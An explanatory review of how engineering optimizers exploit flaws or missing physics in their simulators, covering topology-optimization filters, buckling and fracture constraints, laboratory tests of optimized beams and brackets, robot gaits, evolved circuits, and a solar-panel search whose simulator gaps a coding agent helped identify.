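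One of Gupta and colleagues' examples is a cantilever beam with 20 by 10 elements, 4 by 4 voxels in each element and enough material to fill 30 percent of the region. When they recomputed the optimized beam on a mesh with one element per voxel, its compliance was about 2.8 million times the coarse model's value. In tests on a single element with 8 by 8 voxels, the coarse model overestimated the stiffness by a factor of 10⁸, and some solid pieces in those designs were not attached to anything.

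This happens because the program represents the displacement inside each element with a smooth polynomial. Pulling apart two solid pieces separated by a thin gap makes the displacement jump across the gap. The polynomial cannot jump, so it spreads some of the movement into the solid, which resists being deformed.

A bar that is half solid and half empty shows how large the error can be. If the solid half has a stiffness of 1 and the empty half has the usual tiny stiffness of 10⁻⁹, the empty half stretches almost freely and the whole bar has a stiffness of 2 × 10⁻⁹. A single element with a linear polynomial forces both halves to stretch equally and gives a stiffness of 0.5, which is 250 million times too high. Higher-degree polynomials can bend more sharply, but they are less accurate when the gap is narrow. Gupta and colleagues found that degree four was enough when the gap filled nine tenths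 of an element, but degree twelve was still inadequate when it filled one tenth.

They also showed that the error depends on which designs the search favors. With the SIMP penalty switched off, one version of the cantilever came out grey throughout, and the coarse model scored it very accurately. Raising the exponent from 1 to just 1.1 filled the beam with loose fragments, and the optimizer left empty voxels along the loaded edge. The solver was reliable on the smooth design but wrong by orders of magnitude on the fragmented one, which indicates that the optimizer was exploiting the solver's errors. With linear polynomials, however, the fragments appeared even without the penalty.

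### What filters correct and what they cost

The usual correction is a density filter. It replaces the density of each element with a weighted average over all the elements within a radius r:

ρ̃ᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ ρⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = max(0, r − dᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of elements i and j, so nearer neighbours count for more. In a checkerboard with r equal to 1.5 element widths, the filter gives each square a weight of 1.5, each of its four edge neighbours 0.5 and each of its four diagonal neighbours 0.09. Solid squares then have a density of 0.48 and empty ones 0.52. The solver therefore analyses an almost uniform grey with a stiffness of about E₀/8, and the checkerboard loses its advantage. The filter removes designs that the solver gets badly wrong, but it doesn't make the solver more accurate.

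Filters also limit how fine a design's details can be. Without such a limit, each finer mesh allows thinner members and a slightly better score, so there may be no best design to converge to. *Filters in topology optimization* (Bourdin, 2001) proved that the filtered problem has a solution and that finite element results converge. Papadopoulos adds that suitable regularization, such as filtering, stops checkerboards from persisting as the mesh is refined.

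Averaging blurs every edge. It also sets a minimum feature size, which helps by ruling out members too thin to manufacture. *A Generalized Shape Function Approach for Multimaterial Topology Optimization* (2026) compares three versions of a standard beam problem. The first has no filter, and its designs contain checkerboards. Adding a filter removes them but leaves many grey elements, which don't correspond to any material a factory can buy. The third version therefore adds a projection, which pushes the filtered densities back towards solid or empty.

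Removing the fragments inside multiresolution elements takes stronger filtering. For elements with 8 by 8 voxels, Gupta and colleagues found that a filter radius of 2.6 voxels brought the cantilever's predicted compliance to within 2 percent of the recomputed value, while a radius of 1.4 voxels left the fragments in place. With cubic polynomials and 4 by 4 voxels, the radius had to be 0.7 of an element. The smallest feature is then 1.4 elements wide, so most of the extra resolution that motivated the method is lost. Halving that size required sixth-degree polynomials and more voxels, and Gupta and colleagues doubt that this takes less computation than an ordinary fine mesh.

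A filter of the wrong size can increase the error. In an element that was half solid and half empty, a radius of 3.6 voxels narrowed the gap without closing it, and twelfth-degree polynomials were no longer enough for an accurate model. At 5 voxels the gap closed and the model became accurate again. Combining a filter with projection can also bring the artefacts back. Engineers can manage these problems when optimizing for stiffness, where they know what to look for. According to Gupta and colleagues, it is not known how the method behaves when the objective involves vibration or stress.

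### Stress and ductile failure

A finer mesh does not help when the objective omits the way a part fails. The standard test case is an L-shaped bracket that hangs from its upper end and carries a load at its tip. The stiffest layout concentrates stress at the inner corner, where a real bracket would be likely to crack. The stress can be computed from the same analysis as the stiffness, but minimizing compliance alone does not take the stress into account.

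*An open source Python code for three-dimensional topology optimization in single precision* (2026) repeats the bracket search with a limit on stress. Peak stress fell to 0.70 of its value in the stiffness-only design, the limit set by the constraint. Compliance rose by 12 percent in the main run on the coarse mesh, but by 24 to 26 percent with three variants of the linear solver and with higher numerical precision. These changes led the search to a different layout without altering the physics, so a single run can misstate the increase in compliance by a factor of two.

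*Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization* (2026) takes a less direct approach, penalizing designs whose stiffness depends heavily on a few small spots of material. In one example, compliance rose 9 percent, from 0.078 to 0.085, while peak stress fell from 5.11 to 2.46. The method did not constrain stress, which makes the drop better evidence that the stiffest design had been needlessly fragile. In another example, however, peak stress moved up and down slightly as the penalty changed.

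Russ (2021), in *Topology Optimization for Ductile Failure and Buckling Resistance*, went further and loaded the optimized structures to failure in a more detailed simulation, which added large deformations and growing cracks to the physics used in the optimization. The optimization used a model of aluminium that can deform permanently. Constraints kept every point below a threshold for ductile failure, the tearing of metal after it has stretched, and a separate linear analysis dealt with buckling. Russ and Waisman (2021) describe the formulation in *A novel elastoplastic topology optimization formulation for enhanced failure resistance*.

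The main example is a portal frame, a gateway-shaped structure. The optimizer minimized the volume of material that provides a required reaction force, under four combinations of constraints.

| Constraints used in the search | Share of the region filled with material |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.411 |
| Ductile failure only | 0.416 |
| Buckling only | 0.427 |
| Both | 0.446 |

Russ reports that protecting the frame against both kinds of failure took 8.5 percent more volume, increased its peak load by 19.0 percent and increased the energy it absorbed by 428 percent. The baseline is the frame with neither constraint, since the protected frame's volume of 0.446 is 8.5 percent more than that frame's 0.411.

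The extra material explains little of this, since per unit of volume the corrected frame still carried about 10 percent more load and absorbed nearly five times as much energy. Russ also ran an earlier version of the problem in which all designs had the same mass and the optimizer maximized the work. The gains were 5.2 percent in peak load and 270 percent in work for the frame, and 15.4 and 899 percent for a cantilever, presumably against the design with neither constraint. Energy changes more than load because a structure that buckles early can reach nearly the same peak load, but after much less movement.

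Correcting one gap did not make the other harmless. Among the designs protected against only buckling or only fracture, one failed by buckling and another by fracture. The recomputation was also not a fully independent check, because Russ calibrated both its cracking model and the optimizer's failure threshold to the same three tension tests on round aluminium bars. If the thin members of a frame tear differently from those bars, both models will be wrong in the same way.

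### Buckling in lattices

An airless tire has a soft band beneath the tread that shears as it meets the road. Rubber is soft enough for this band but turns some of the motion into heat, which wastes fuel. In *Metamaterial topology optimization of non-pneumatic tires with stress and buckling constraints*, Maharaj and James (2019) therefore searched for a lattice of hard plastic that would be as soft as required when sheared by 10 percent, with the stress in the plastic below a fatigue limit of 40 MPa.

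They then checked twelve plastic lattices that the optimizer had produced without a buckling constraint. Only two could take the full working load without buckling. The median design buckled at about a third of that load, and the worst at a tenth.

With a buckling constraint in the search, the optimizer found lattices that had the required softness and passed the check. Six of them can each be compared with an earlier design that had the same starting pattern, symmetry and algorithm. The new lattice used the same volume of plastic in one pair and more in the other five, by a third at most, with a median increase of about 15 percent. Oddly, the corrected lattices tend to have thinner members. The optimizer splits a thick strut into several slender ones that brace each other.

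This example is weaker evidence of exploitation than it first appears. Any lattice that is only a tenth solid has slender members, and without buckling figures for hand-drawn lattices, nobody can tell how much the search worsened the problem. The example does show that stress limits alone are not enough. The corrected lattices may also be less safe than their scores suggest, because the check assumes perfect geometry, and bracing members against each other can make a structure sensitive to small flaws.

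An optimizer can also miss buckling even when its purpose is to prevent it. In *Extremal Structures with Embedded Pre-Failure Indicators*, Christensen, Engqvist and colleagues (2024) designed a block to resist compression for as long as possible. To save computing time, the optimizer treated the block's fine internal lattice as a continuous material, which is accurate only if the cells are extremely small. It predicted that the block would buckle at 2.07 times a reference compression. Their three-dimensional analysis of the actual lattice gave 0.85, because the lattice walls buckled long before the block as a whole.

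They added a constraint against buckling of the walls and searched again. The prediction fell to 1.56, but the recomputed value rose to 1.93, and tests on printed specimens confirmed that the second block was much stronger. Comparing only the two predictions would have led to choosing the weaker block. Part of the increase from 1.56 to 1.93 comes from turning the continuous material into a real lattice, which raised the filled share of the block from 30 to about 32 percent. Both blocks gained the same amount of material, so this does not explain the difference between them.

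Accounting for missing physics sometimes requires a kind of design the original search would never choose. In *Exploiting Additive Manufacturing Infill in Topology Optimization for Improved Buckling Load*, Clausen, Aage and Sigmund (2016) optimized beams with a solid skin and a porous core, which 3D printers can make easily. Their buckling load could be more than four times that of solid structures optimized under the same conditions, depending on the core material.

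A rough calculation for a flat strut shows why a search for stiffness avoids porous cores. Suppose a designer takes a solid strut and spreads the same material over twice the width at half the density. At that density, the best porous material that is equally stiff in all directions has a quarter of the solid's stiffness. The strut's resistance to compression is proportional to stiffness times width, so it halves. Its resistance to bending is proportional to stiffness times the cube of the width, so it doubles, as does the load at which the strut bows sideways. A search that scores only compliance counts the loss in compression resistance but not the gain in bending resistance. A solid skin improves the tradeoff further because material far from the centre contributes most to bending resistance.

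### Misplaced joints and missing members

When an optimizer designs a truss to carry a load from one point to another, the simplest result is a straight line of four bars joined by hinges. In theory this truss is perfectly efficient, but it folds up under compression if one hinge is slightly out of line.

*Optimal Design of Trusses With Geometric Imperfections* (Jalalpour, Igusa and Guest, 2011) built such errors into the search. Its method converts uncertain joint positions into equivalent random forces and lets the effect of one misplaced joint spread through the structure, as it does in buckling. For the line of bars under compression, the optimizer added bracing around the uncertain hinge, and braced the whole column when the expected error was larger. Under tension, the straight line remained the best design at the full load, because tension straightens out the errors.

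Jalalpour and colleagues then compared two cantilever trusses designed with the same limit on material. They made 100 copies of each, displacing every joint at random with a standard deviation of 5 percent of a bar's length, and computed how each copy bent under an increasing load. To make the comparison fair, they replaced the hinges within straight runs of bars with rigid connections, because the ordinary design would otherwise have collapsed under almost no load. They counted a truss as failed when its tip had moved 8 units.

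Every copy of the ordinary optimum failed before the load reached 0.032 units. Only 4 copies of the corrected truss had failed by that point, and the next failures came at more than three times that load. The corrected truss was slightly more flexible under very small loads, so an engineer who tested both trusses only under such loads would have wrongly preferred the ordinary one.

Jalalpour and colleagues had set the design load at 0.3 units, but both trusses failed below it. All copies of the corrected truss had failed by about 0.19 units, a little under six times 0.032. The corrected search still estimates stiffness with an approximation to the nonlinear behaviour, and they say that only a full nonlinear analysis can establish how much better the result is.

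Optimized structures are also vulnerable to damage, because the search removes any member that carries no load in the intact structure. *Structural optimization of components and joints in assemblies considering fail-safety* (Ambrozkiewicz, 2022) describes such designs as usually highly sensitive to the loss of a single load path, which aircraft parts in particular must survive. The direct correction is to simulate the loss of material wherever damage might occur and optimize for the worst case. Each damage scenario needs its own analysis at every step of the search, so the method requires a very large amount of computation.

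Ambrozkiewicz splits the problem into two stages. The first limits how much material the optimizer may put in any one neighbourhood, which forces it to build many smaller members instead of a few large ones and so gives the structure alternative load paths. The second adjusts the outlines of those members to improve the structure's performance in the worst damage scenario. In the two-dimensional examples, the method needed at most 5.6 times as many analyses as ordinary topology optimization, about a thousandth of what earlier methods for explicit damage scenarios required. The main obstacle to this correction is computing time, which can be enough on its own to leave a known gap in the model uncorrected.

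### One load and one flight condition

An evaluator can compute everything correctly for the conditions it is given and still mislead if the product has to work under other conditions. In an extreme case from Jalalpour and colleagues, the ordinary optimum for a truss in an L-shaped region carries its specified load efficiently but can rotate freely under any horizontal force. The objective did not include a horizontal force, so the problem omitted a requirement rather than physics.

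The remedy is to score every design under several loads. Engineers can minimize a weighted average of the results, but they have to choose the weights, and the design may perform poorly under a load with a low weight. They can instead minimize the worst result. *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization* uses this approach when several loads compete, and it reduced the fragile spots across all of them without preset weights.

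Wing design has a well-known version of the problem. The drag of an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, depends on the speed and on the lift the wing must produce. The MIT aerodynamicist Mark Drela pointed out in 1998 that when an optimizer minimizes drag at a single flight condition, it fits the surface so closely to the airflow at that condition that drag increases at nearby ones. Near the speed of sound, for example, the optimizer can nearly eliminate the shock wave above the wing at the chosen speed by reshaping the surface, but a strong shock may return if the aircraft flies slightly faster.

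An airfoil optimized for one speed can lose most of its predicted gain when the aircraft also flies at other speeds. In a hypothetical example, a conventional airfoil has 100 units of drag at each of three speeds, and the aircraft spends half its time at the middle speed and a quarter at each of the others. Optimizing for only the middle speed lowers the drag there to 90 but raises it to 108 at the other two. The average drag is then 99, so the aircraft keeps 10% of the predicted 10-unit reduction. Optimizing for all three speeds might give 94 at the middle speed and 97 at the others. The average would then be 95.5, which is 45% of the reduction originally predicted.

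Designing for several conditions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A shape with dozens of adjustable parameters can perform well at the three speeds used in the search and badly between them, so shapes with more parameters need to be tested under more conditions during the search. Recomputing the drag at other speeds afterward takes little computation and helps show whether the search included enough of them.

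### Errors that a second model shares with the first

Recomputation can only reveal effects that the second model contains and computes correctly. A model can contain an effect and still miscalculate it. *Formulation-dependent linearized buckling of stiffened shell panels* (2026) compares an in-house buckling program with a commercial one on thin panels with stiffening ribs. In one case, the in-house program based the stiffness of an artificial spring, which exists only to keep the equations solvable, on the stiffest rib in the panel. It predicted a buckling load factor of 8.71, while the commercial program predicted 4.53. On an optimized panel, the two programs disagreed by between 1.3 and 10 percent, depending on the value of another numerical constant.

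After tuning, the two programs agreed closely, which is good evidence that they solve the same equations. But these are linearized buckling equations, which leave out how dents and crooked ribs affect a real panel's strength. Comparing similar programs works well for finding solver errors, but it is a poor test for physics that both leave out.

The assumptions behind richer models are also choices. Jalalpour and colleagues had to pick a size for the joint errors in their trusses and used 5 percent of a bar's length, but the errors in a real workshop may be smaller or larger. They may also be correlated, for instance when a badly made jig shifts a whole row of joints in the same direction. With the fail-safe methods, the engineer chooses the sizes and shapes of damage to protect against.

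Repeated use also weakens a check. If an engineer runs fifty optimized designs through a better model and builds the one with the best result, that model has become part of the search, and the optimizer's curse applies again. The engineer can avoid this by checking the chosen design with a third model or a physical test that was not used to select it.

Russ ends by recommending that engineers verify optimized designs by experiment or with more detailed simulation. Simulation is cheaper and shows where and why a structure fails, but only an experiment can reveal an effect that nobody thought to include in the model.

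## Testing optimized structures and devices in the laboratory

Laboratory specimens have flaws unrelated to their shape, such as a weak batch of concrete or a rough surface. A single disappointing result could come from those flaws or from physics missing from the model.

Testing conventional parts made the same way helps distinguish the two causes. Suppose optimized brackets reach 70 percent of their predicted strength on average, while hand-designed brackets from the same printer reach 95 percent of theirs. The extra 25-point shortfall suggests that the search exploited its model. If both kinds reach only 70 percent, the printer or the material is the more likely cause. The number of copies also matters. If the strength of identical copies has a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two averages of three copies has a standard error of about 12 points, so a gap of 25 points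 is only just convincing.

### Plain concrete beams

For *Design, Fabrication, and Testing of Plain Concrete Beams Using Topology Optimization*, Jewett (2018) cast 15 beams at MIT and loaded them until they broke. Each beam was 36 inches long, up to 9 inches deep and 3 inches thick. It stood on a central support and carried four equal loads, like the crosspiece at the top of a bridge pier. The total design load was 2,000 pounds (8.9 kN).

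Concrete is much weaker in tension than in compression. Jewett compared an ordinary search, which minimized compliance and ignored this difference, with a search written for concrete, which minimized the volume of material while keeping stresses within concrete's limits. The tensile strength was unknown until the concrete cured, so Jewett ran the second search with two assumed values, 566 and 424 pounds per square inch (psi).

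| Design (three beams each) | Share of region filled | Average failure load (lb) | Range (lb) | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 50% | 5,095 | 3,598–6,389 | Tension in the top member |
| Stress limits, 566 psi | 51% | 3,363 | 2,952–3,907 | Shear beside an inner load |
| Stress limits, 424 psi | 56% | 4,820 | 4,558–4,967 | Not analysed |
| Compliance, with one steel bar | 50% | 17,769 | 15,867–19,533 | Glue at the support |
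| Solid control | 100% | 25,258 | 23,690–27,283 | Shear |

Every optimized beam carried more than its design load. Part of the margin came from the concrete, whose tensile strength turned out to be 642 psi. If a beam's strength rises in proportion to the concrete's tensile strength, the two stress-limited designs should have failed at about 2,270 and 3,030 pounds. They carried roughly one and a half times as much, so the model underestimated the strength of both.

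To Jewett's surprise, the ordinary search produced stronger beams than the search written for concrete, with almost the same amount of material. The averages alone don't show this, because the weakest compliance beam broke at a lower load than the strongest beam of the 566 psi design. The beams came from several batches of concrete, however, and one batch supplied two beams of each design. In that batch, the compliance beams broke at an average of 5,844 pounds and the stress-limited beams at 3,091, with no overlap.

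Jewett attributes the difference to rounding the densities after the search. Both searches had to keep every member at least 2 inches wide so that the beams could be cast. Struts of that width were far stronger than the loads required, so the stress-limited search gave them intermediate densities, which can't be cast in concrete. Jewett made every element with a density above one half solid and left the others empty. In a new analysis of the rounded shape, the highest stress had moved from the middle of the top member to a spot just outside an inner load, where the real beams sheared. Rounding hardly changed the compliance design, whose beams broke in the top member, as the analysis suggested.

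The match between the computed and actual locations is better evidence than the difference in strength, and it points to neither scatter nor exploitation. The search had scored one shape and the laboratory tested another. Recomputing the final shape could have revealed the problem before anyone poured concrete. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the search written for concrete, which was designed to save material at 2,000 pounds, not to add strength beyond that.

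Stiffness measurements are less useful here. When one of the four displacement gauges gave an implausible reading, Jewett discarded it and doubled the reading from the matching gauge on the other side.

The unoptimized control, a set of solid beams, can't measure the optimizer's contribution because it contained twice as much concrete as the compliance beams. The solid beams carried five times the load. A conventional shape with half the concrete, such as a shallower or tapered beam, would have been a useful baseline. The steel bar shows how far the test was from practice. It more than tripled the strength of the compliance design, and the beams were still intact when the glue at their supports gave way.

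### Reinforced beams that split

Engineers often treat a cracked reinforced concrete beam as a truss in which concrete struts carry compression and steel ties carry tension. An optimizer can choose the layout of that truss. In 2019, Jewett and the MIT engineer Josephine Carstensen tested beams designed this way against a control with a standard truss layout. *Improving the Ductility of Concrete Beams Reinforced with Topologically Optimized Steel* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the optimized layout was structurally more efficient but not very ductile, meaning it could not deform much before losing its strength. Most of the optimized specimens in the 2019 tests split abruptly along their struts, as did those in *Experimental Investigation of Topology-Optimized Deep Reinforced Concrete Beams with Reduced Concrete Volume* (Liu, Jewett and Carstensen, 2020).

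The truss model leaves out the cause of the splitting. It treats a strut as a line, but real compression spreads out towards the middle of a strut and narrows again towards the other end. Where the compression changes direction, it pulls the concrete apart sideways. Under a European design rule, this sideways force can be up to a quarter of the force in the strut. Without steel across the strut, the concrete has to resist it alone.

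The optimization that Shao and colleagues started from also left out the difference in strength between steel and concrete, although it included their difference in stiffness. In the resulting layout, the stress in the steel ties is √(E_steel / E_concrete) = √(200/41.6) ≈ 2.2 times the stress in the concrete struts. The steel could take 3.3 times as much stress as the concrete, so the struts reach their limit while the ties are still well below theirs. Engineers prefer the steel to yield by then, because yielding steel stretches a long way before it breaks and gives people warning.

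Shao and colleagues built two beams of each of four designs, using a very strong concrete with short steel fibres, and bent them until they failed.

| Design | Steel (cm³) | Behaviour after the first peak in load |
|---|---|---|
| Original optimization | 334 | Load fell quickly |
| With steel across the struts | 443 | Load rose to a second, higher peak |
| With less steel across the struts | 426 | Load stayed roughly level |
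| New search with strength limits | 307 | Load fell gradually |

All the designs behaved almost identically up to a first peak of about 470 kN, when the top strut began to split. The omissions therefore had little effect on the first peak but did affect what happened afterward, so an experiment that recorded only that peak would have shown no problem. Adding steel across the struts fixed the design but required 27 to 33 percent more steel. Including the strength limits in the search used 8 percent less steel than the original and still made the failure more gradual, though less so than adding steel did.

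These tests had no conventionally designed control, so they show the effect of the omissions but not that the search exploited them. Any concrete strut pushes outwards in this way, whether a person or a program places it, which is why building codes already require steel across struts. A hand-drawn truss without that steel would presumably split too.

### Printed engine brackets

In 2013 General Electric (GE) asked the public to redesign a 1.8 kg titanium bracket that holds up an engine's cover while mechanics work inside. Almost 700 people entered, using any software they liked. *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge*, by Carter, Erno and colleagues, describes how the company chose among the entries. The judges sorted them by volume, started with the lightest and computed the stresses under four prescribed loads. They stopped after finding ten brackets whose highest stress stayed below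 the yield stress, at which the metal starts to deform permanently.

GE printed the ten finalists and loaded them in a testing machine. One bracket failed under axial loads of 8,000 to 9,500 pounds, and the other nine went on to a twisting test, according to GE's news story *jet engine bracket from indonesia wins 3d printing*. Carter and colleagues apply a stricter standard, which is whether a bracket deformed permanently. The judges checked for this by looking for any bend in the curve of load against displacement. The top three brackets showed no bend that the judges could measure, but some of the other seven did. So between two and seven of the ten deformed permanently under loads that all ten had survived in the simulation.

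Coarse meshes and weaker material than assumed probably don't explain the failures. The judges had repeated the closest calculations with finer meshes, and no result changed. They also printed test bars beside the brackets and measured the same yield stress, 131,000 psi, that the rules had assumed. The simulation treated the bolts, the pin and the mounting surface as perfectly rigid, whereas real ones flex and shift the load. That could explain some of the failures, but Carter and colleagues don't diagnose them individually.

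The way designs were selected may explain much of the result. The contest rewarded the lightest bracket that just passed a stress check with no safety factor. If the simulation's errors are small and balanced, about half of the brackets with a computed peak stress exactly at the limit will still yield. Choosing the lightest designs that pass also favours those whose stress the simulation underestimates, as in the optimizer's curse. Repeat copies of each bracket would help separate these effects from flaws in individual prints, but Carter and colleagues describe none.

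The winning bracket, by the Indonesian designer M. Arie Kurniawan, weighed about 80 percent less than the original and carried the required loads, so by that test it kept its entire predicted gain. But the original was easy to improve on, because GE had picked it knowing that a lighter version could do the job. GE also did not report loading the original bracket in the same machine.

All of these loads were static. A part that survives a load once can still crack after many thousands of repetitions, and a rough printed surface makes this more likely because cracks start at small notches. As a rule of thumb, the number of cycles a metal survives falls as a power of the stress:

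N ∝ σ^(−m)

If fatigue life falls as the fifth power of stress (m = 5), notches that raise the local stress by 30 percent shorten it by a factor of 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. The same notches may have little effect in a static test, because ductile metal yields slightly at the notch and passes load to the surrounding metal. Roughness tends to matter more in optimized shapes because their thin members have more surface for their volume than a solid block.

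Printed metal can also have different strengths along and across its layers. The contest rules specified a single yield stress for all directions, and GE printed every finalist in the same orientation. A bracket that passed might perform differently if a factory turned it on its side to print it faster. The GE bracket carries its design loads only during maintenance, but it also vibrates with the engine in flight. A design check for production parts would therefore have to cover both fatigue and how strength varies with direction.

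### Small errors in shape

Optimization can also make copies of a design vary more. In *Characterization of fracture in topology-optimized bioinspired networks*, Nguyen, Peetz and colleagues (2019) studied this in networks of struts that resemble the spongy tissue inside bone. They generated 84 flat networks, twelve for each of seven mixes of stiffness, surface area and resistance to buckling. Instead of building specimens, they crushed the networks in a simulation that removed each strut when its stress reached a limit.

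The networks optimized almost entirely for stiffness carried the highest peak loads on average, but their peak loads varied the most. On average, 61 percent of their area carried almost no stress, and in some networks a few struts carried nearly all the stress. Nguyen and colleagues then shifted every joint at random by about 1 percent of the structure's length. The stiffness-optimized networks were sensitive to these shifts, while some networks designed with a strong emphasis on buckling resistance became stronger.

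If printed networks behave the same way, two copies that look identical could break at very different loads. Wide scatter in a laboratory test would then come partly from the design. Engineers could reduce it by manufacturing more carefully or by including small manufacturing errors in the search, as they have done for trusses with misplaced joints.

Optical chips have a version of this problem in which every copy deviates from the design in the same direction. An optimizer can arrange regions of silicon and glass to steer light of a chosen wavelength from one channel to another. Manufacturers etch the pattern, and etching for slightly too long narrows every silicon feature by a few nanometres. Because the device works by interference, these changes shift the wavelength at which it performs best.

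A hypothetical device shows how much this can cost. Suppose that an optimized component passes 95 percent of the light at its design wavelength, and half of that if its response shifts by 5 nanometres. Its transmission after a shift of d nanometres is roughly

T = 0.95 / (1 + (d/5)²)

If over-etching causes a shift of 8 nanometres, the component passes only 27 percent of the light, so a conventional component that passes 60 percent over a broad range of wavelengths would be better. Ten copies from the same production run would all perform about equally badly, which could lead an engineer to blame the optical simulation instead of the etching. A conventional component on the same chip would provide a control at almost no cost.

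The usual correction is to score three versions of each candidate. The projection step described earlier produces them by making an element solid when its filtered density exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives the intended shape, 0.6 gives a thinner, over-etched shape, and 0.4 gives a thicker, under-etched one. The search then maximizes the worst of the three scores. In the example, it might return a component that passes 85 percent at best but loses half of that only after a shift of 20 nanometres. With the same etching error, it would pass 73 percent. That is 13 points more than the conventional component, or 0.38 of the 35-point gain that the first simulation predicted.

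### Gaits that work only in simulation

Walking robots are a hard test for a simulator because their motion depends on brief contacts between feet and floor. A small error in the friction model can decide whether a simulated foot grips or slides. In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) proposed that high performance in simulation often conflicts with performance on the physical robot, because the fastest simulated gaits tend to exploit badly modelled effects.

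Their correction adds a second objective and leaves the simulator unchanged. The program occasionally runs a gait on the real robot and measures how much the motion differs from the simulated one. It uses these measurements to estimate the difference for similar, untested gaits, then looks for gaits with a high score and a small estimated difference. Koos and colleagues applied the method to a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walker, and about ten trials on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that worked well.

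A hypothetical example shows why the second objective helps. Suppose a hand-designed gait covers 60 centimetres in a trial. One optimized gait covers 120 centimetres in simulation but only 40 on the floor, while another covers 90 in simulation and 85 on the floor. A search that maximizes only simulated distance picks the first optimized gait, whose retained share is −20/60, or about −0.33. The second has a retained share of 25/30, or about 0.83. To recognize the better gait, an engineer has to run both on the robot or estimate how each will transfer.

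Another approach is to vary the simulated robot during the search. A group at Ghent University that includes Joni Dambre randomized the body parameters of a flexible four-legged robot and found that this made the search more likely to find gaits that worked on the real machine. A gait that depends on one exact value of a spring's stiffness scores badly when that value keeps changing.

### Circuits evolved on a real chip

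A search can avoid the simulator by running every candidate on hardware. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex did this in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), using a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

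Each circuit could use up to 100 of the chip's logic cells and had no clock to measure time. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible with these limits. An evolutionary search with a population of 50 circuits solved it in two to three weeks. The program loaded each circuit onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the tones and scored the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two tones.

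Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values one at a time and keeping each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. This left only 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them. He suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Designers of digital circuits deliberately use a model that excludes such effects, so a search that evaluated circuits with that model could not have rewarded them for using these effects.

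The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had been exposed to during the search. The output for the faster tone began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and the output for the slower tone began to flicker when he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, a milder effect than popular accounts of the experiment suggest. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson had not yet tried a second chip. Still, even two regions of one chip differed enough to matter, and a customer who bought only the best circuit would not have had the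 rest of the population to draw from.

The instrument that averaged the output voltage in the physical test responded slightly differently to the two tones, by about 0.7 percent judging from the constants Thompson used to correct it. Before the correction, a circuit that just copied its input to its output received a small positive score, and the search got stuck on such useless circuits. Replacing the simulator with a measurement had removed the gaps in the circuit model, but the scores now depended on the measuring instrument, and the search could exploit its error.

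An optimized device can also depend on its surroundings. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, from physical transistors. Their paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, reports that the experiment instead produced a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers and passed them on as its output. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) reports that a long track on the circuit board had served as the antenna. The output measurements were real, but the score did not require the circuit to work without computers nearby, as an oscillator must.

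None of these experiments compared its circuit with a conventional one under the same changes of temperature or location, so they don't show how much of the fragility came from the unconstrained search. Conventional designers make circuits reliable by using clocks, extra components and strict rules about which parts may interact. Thompson's circuit used less silicon because it did without these.

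As a correction, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different production batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could work in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He did not think success was certain, because no set of ten chips covers every combination of conditions. A circuit that relied on radio signals in the laboratory could also pass on all ten chips, because they would share that laboratory.

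## Automated searches that exploited a simulator and were then corrected

Engineers who find that a search has exploited its simulator can change the simulator and search again. Brenner and colleagues did this repeatedly in their solar-panel study. They first gave Google's coding agent, Antigravity, the paper that described the open cube and asked it to reproduce the results. The agent found the original simulation code online, got it running and matched the published yields. It also found several small errors, including one in the angle at which reflected light enters a second panel, and the team fixed them. More serious gaps in the simulator appeared only when the search began proposing designs.

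### Panels in mid-air

The simulator did not model gravity, so the first run could produce floating panels, which scored about four times as high as a flat plate. Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a check that every panel connects to the ground.

1. Label every corner by its position, so that corners in the same place get the same label.
2. List the panels that touch the ground.
3. Add every panel that shares a corner with a panel on the list, and repeat until the list stops growing.
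4. If any panel is missing from the list, reduce the score heavily.

The check rejects loose panels, but it tests only whether panels touch, not whether the connection is strong. Two panels that touch at a single point count as joined, much like the solid squares in the checkerboard patterns that topology optimization wrongly favored. A large plate resting on one thin sliver would also pass.

The missing weight cannot explain the whole score, as an energy balance shows. The direct sunlight that crosses a cubic box of width s is

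P = I s² [cos θ + sin θ (|sin φ| + |cos φ|)]

Here I is the strength of the sunlight, θ is the sun's angle from vertical and φ is its compass direction, measured from one of the walls. Over 21 June in Boston, with the study's formula for I, this adds up to 2.16 times the sunlight that falls on the base. A flat panel on the base loses about 16 percent of its light to reflection, so even a structure that absorbed every ray crossing the box would yield only about 2.6 times as much as the panel.

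If the reported factor of four is right, the simulator must have counted some light more than once or accepted panels outside the box, and both are plausible. Brenner and colleagues also list designs that avoided shadows by placing panels outside the box, and they told the language model that any such design scores zero.

### Slivers that let light through

With the connection check in place, the search again found designs with very high scores, this time containing stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. The scores came from a solver error. When the gap between panels was small enough, rounding made the simulator's shade test fail, and light passed through solid material.

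Five panels stacked on the base, with gaps too small for the test, would each be counted as in full sunlight, even though the lower four would actually be dark. Together they would score five times as much as one panel.

The correction penalized overlapping panels. Like a density filter, it does not fix the solver's error, so rescoring the winning designs with a different ray tracer would be a useful further check.

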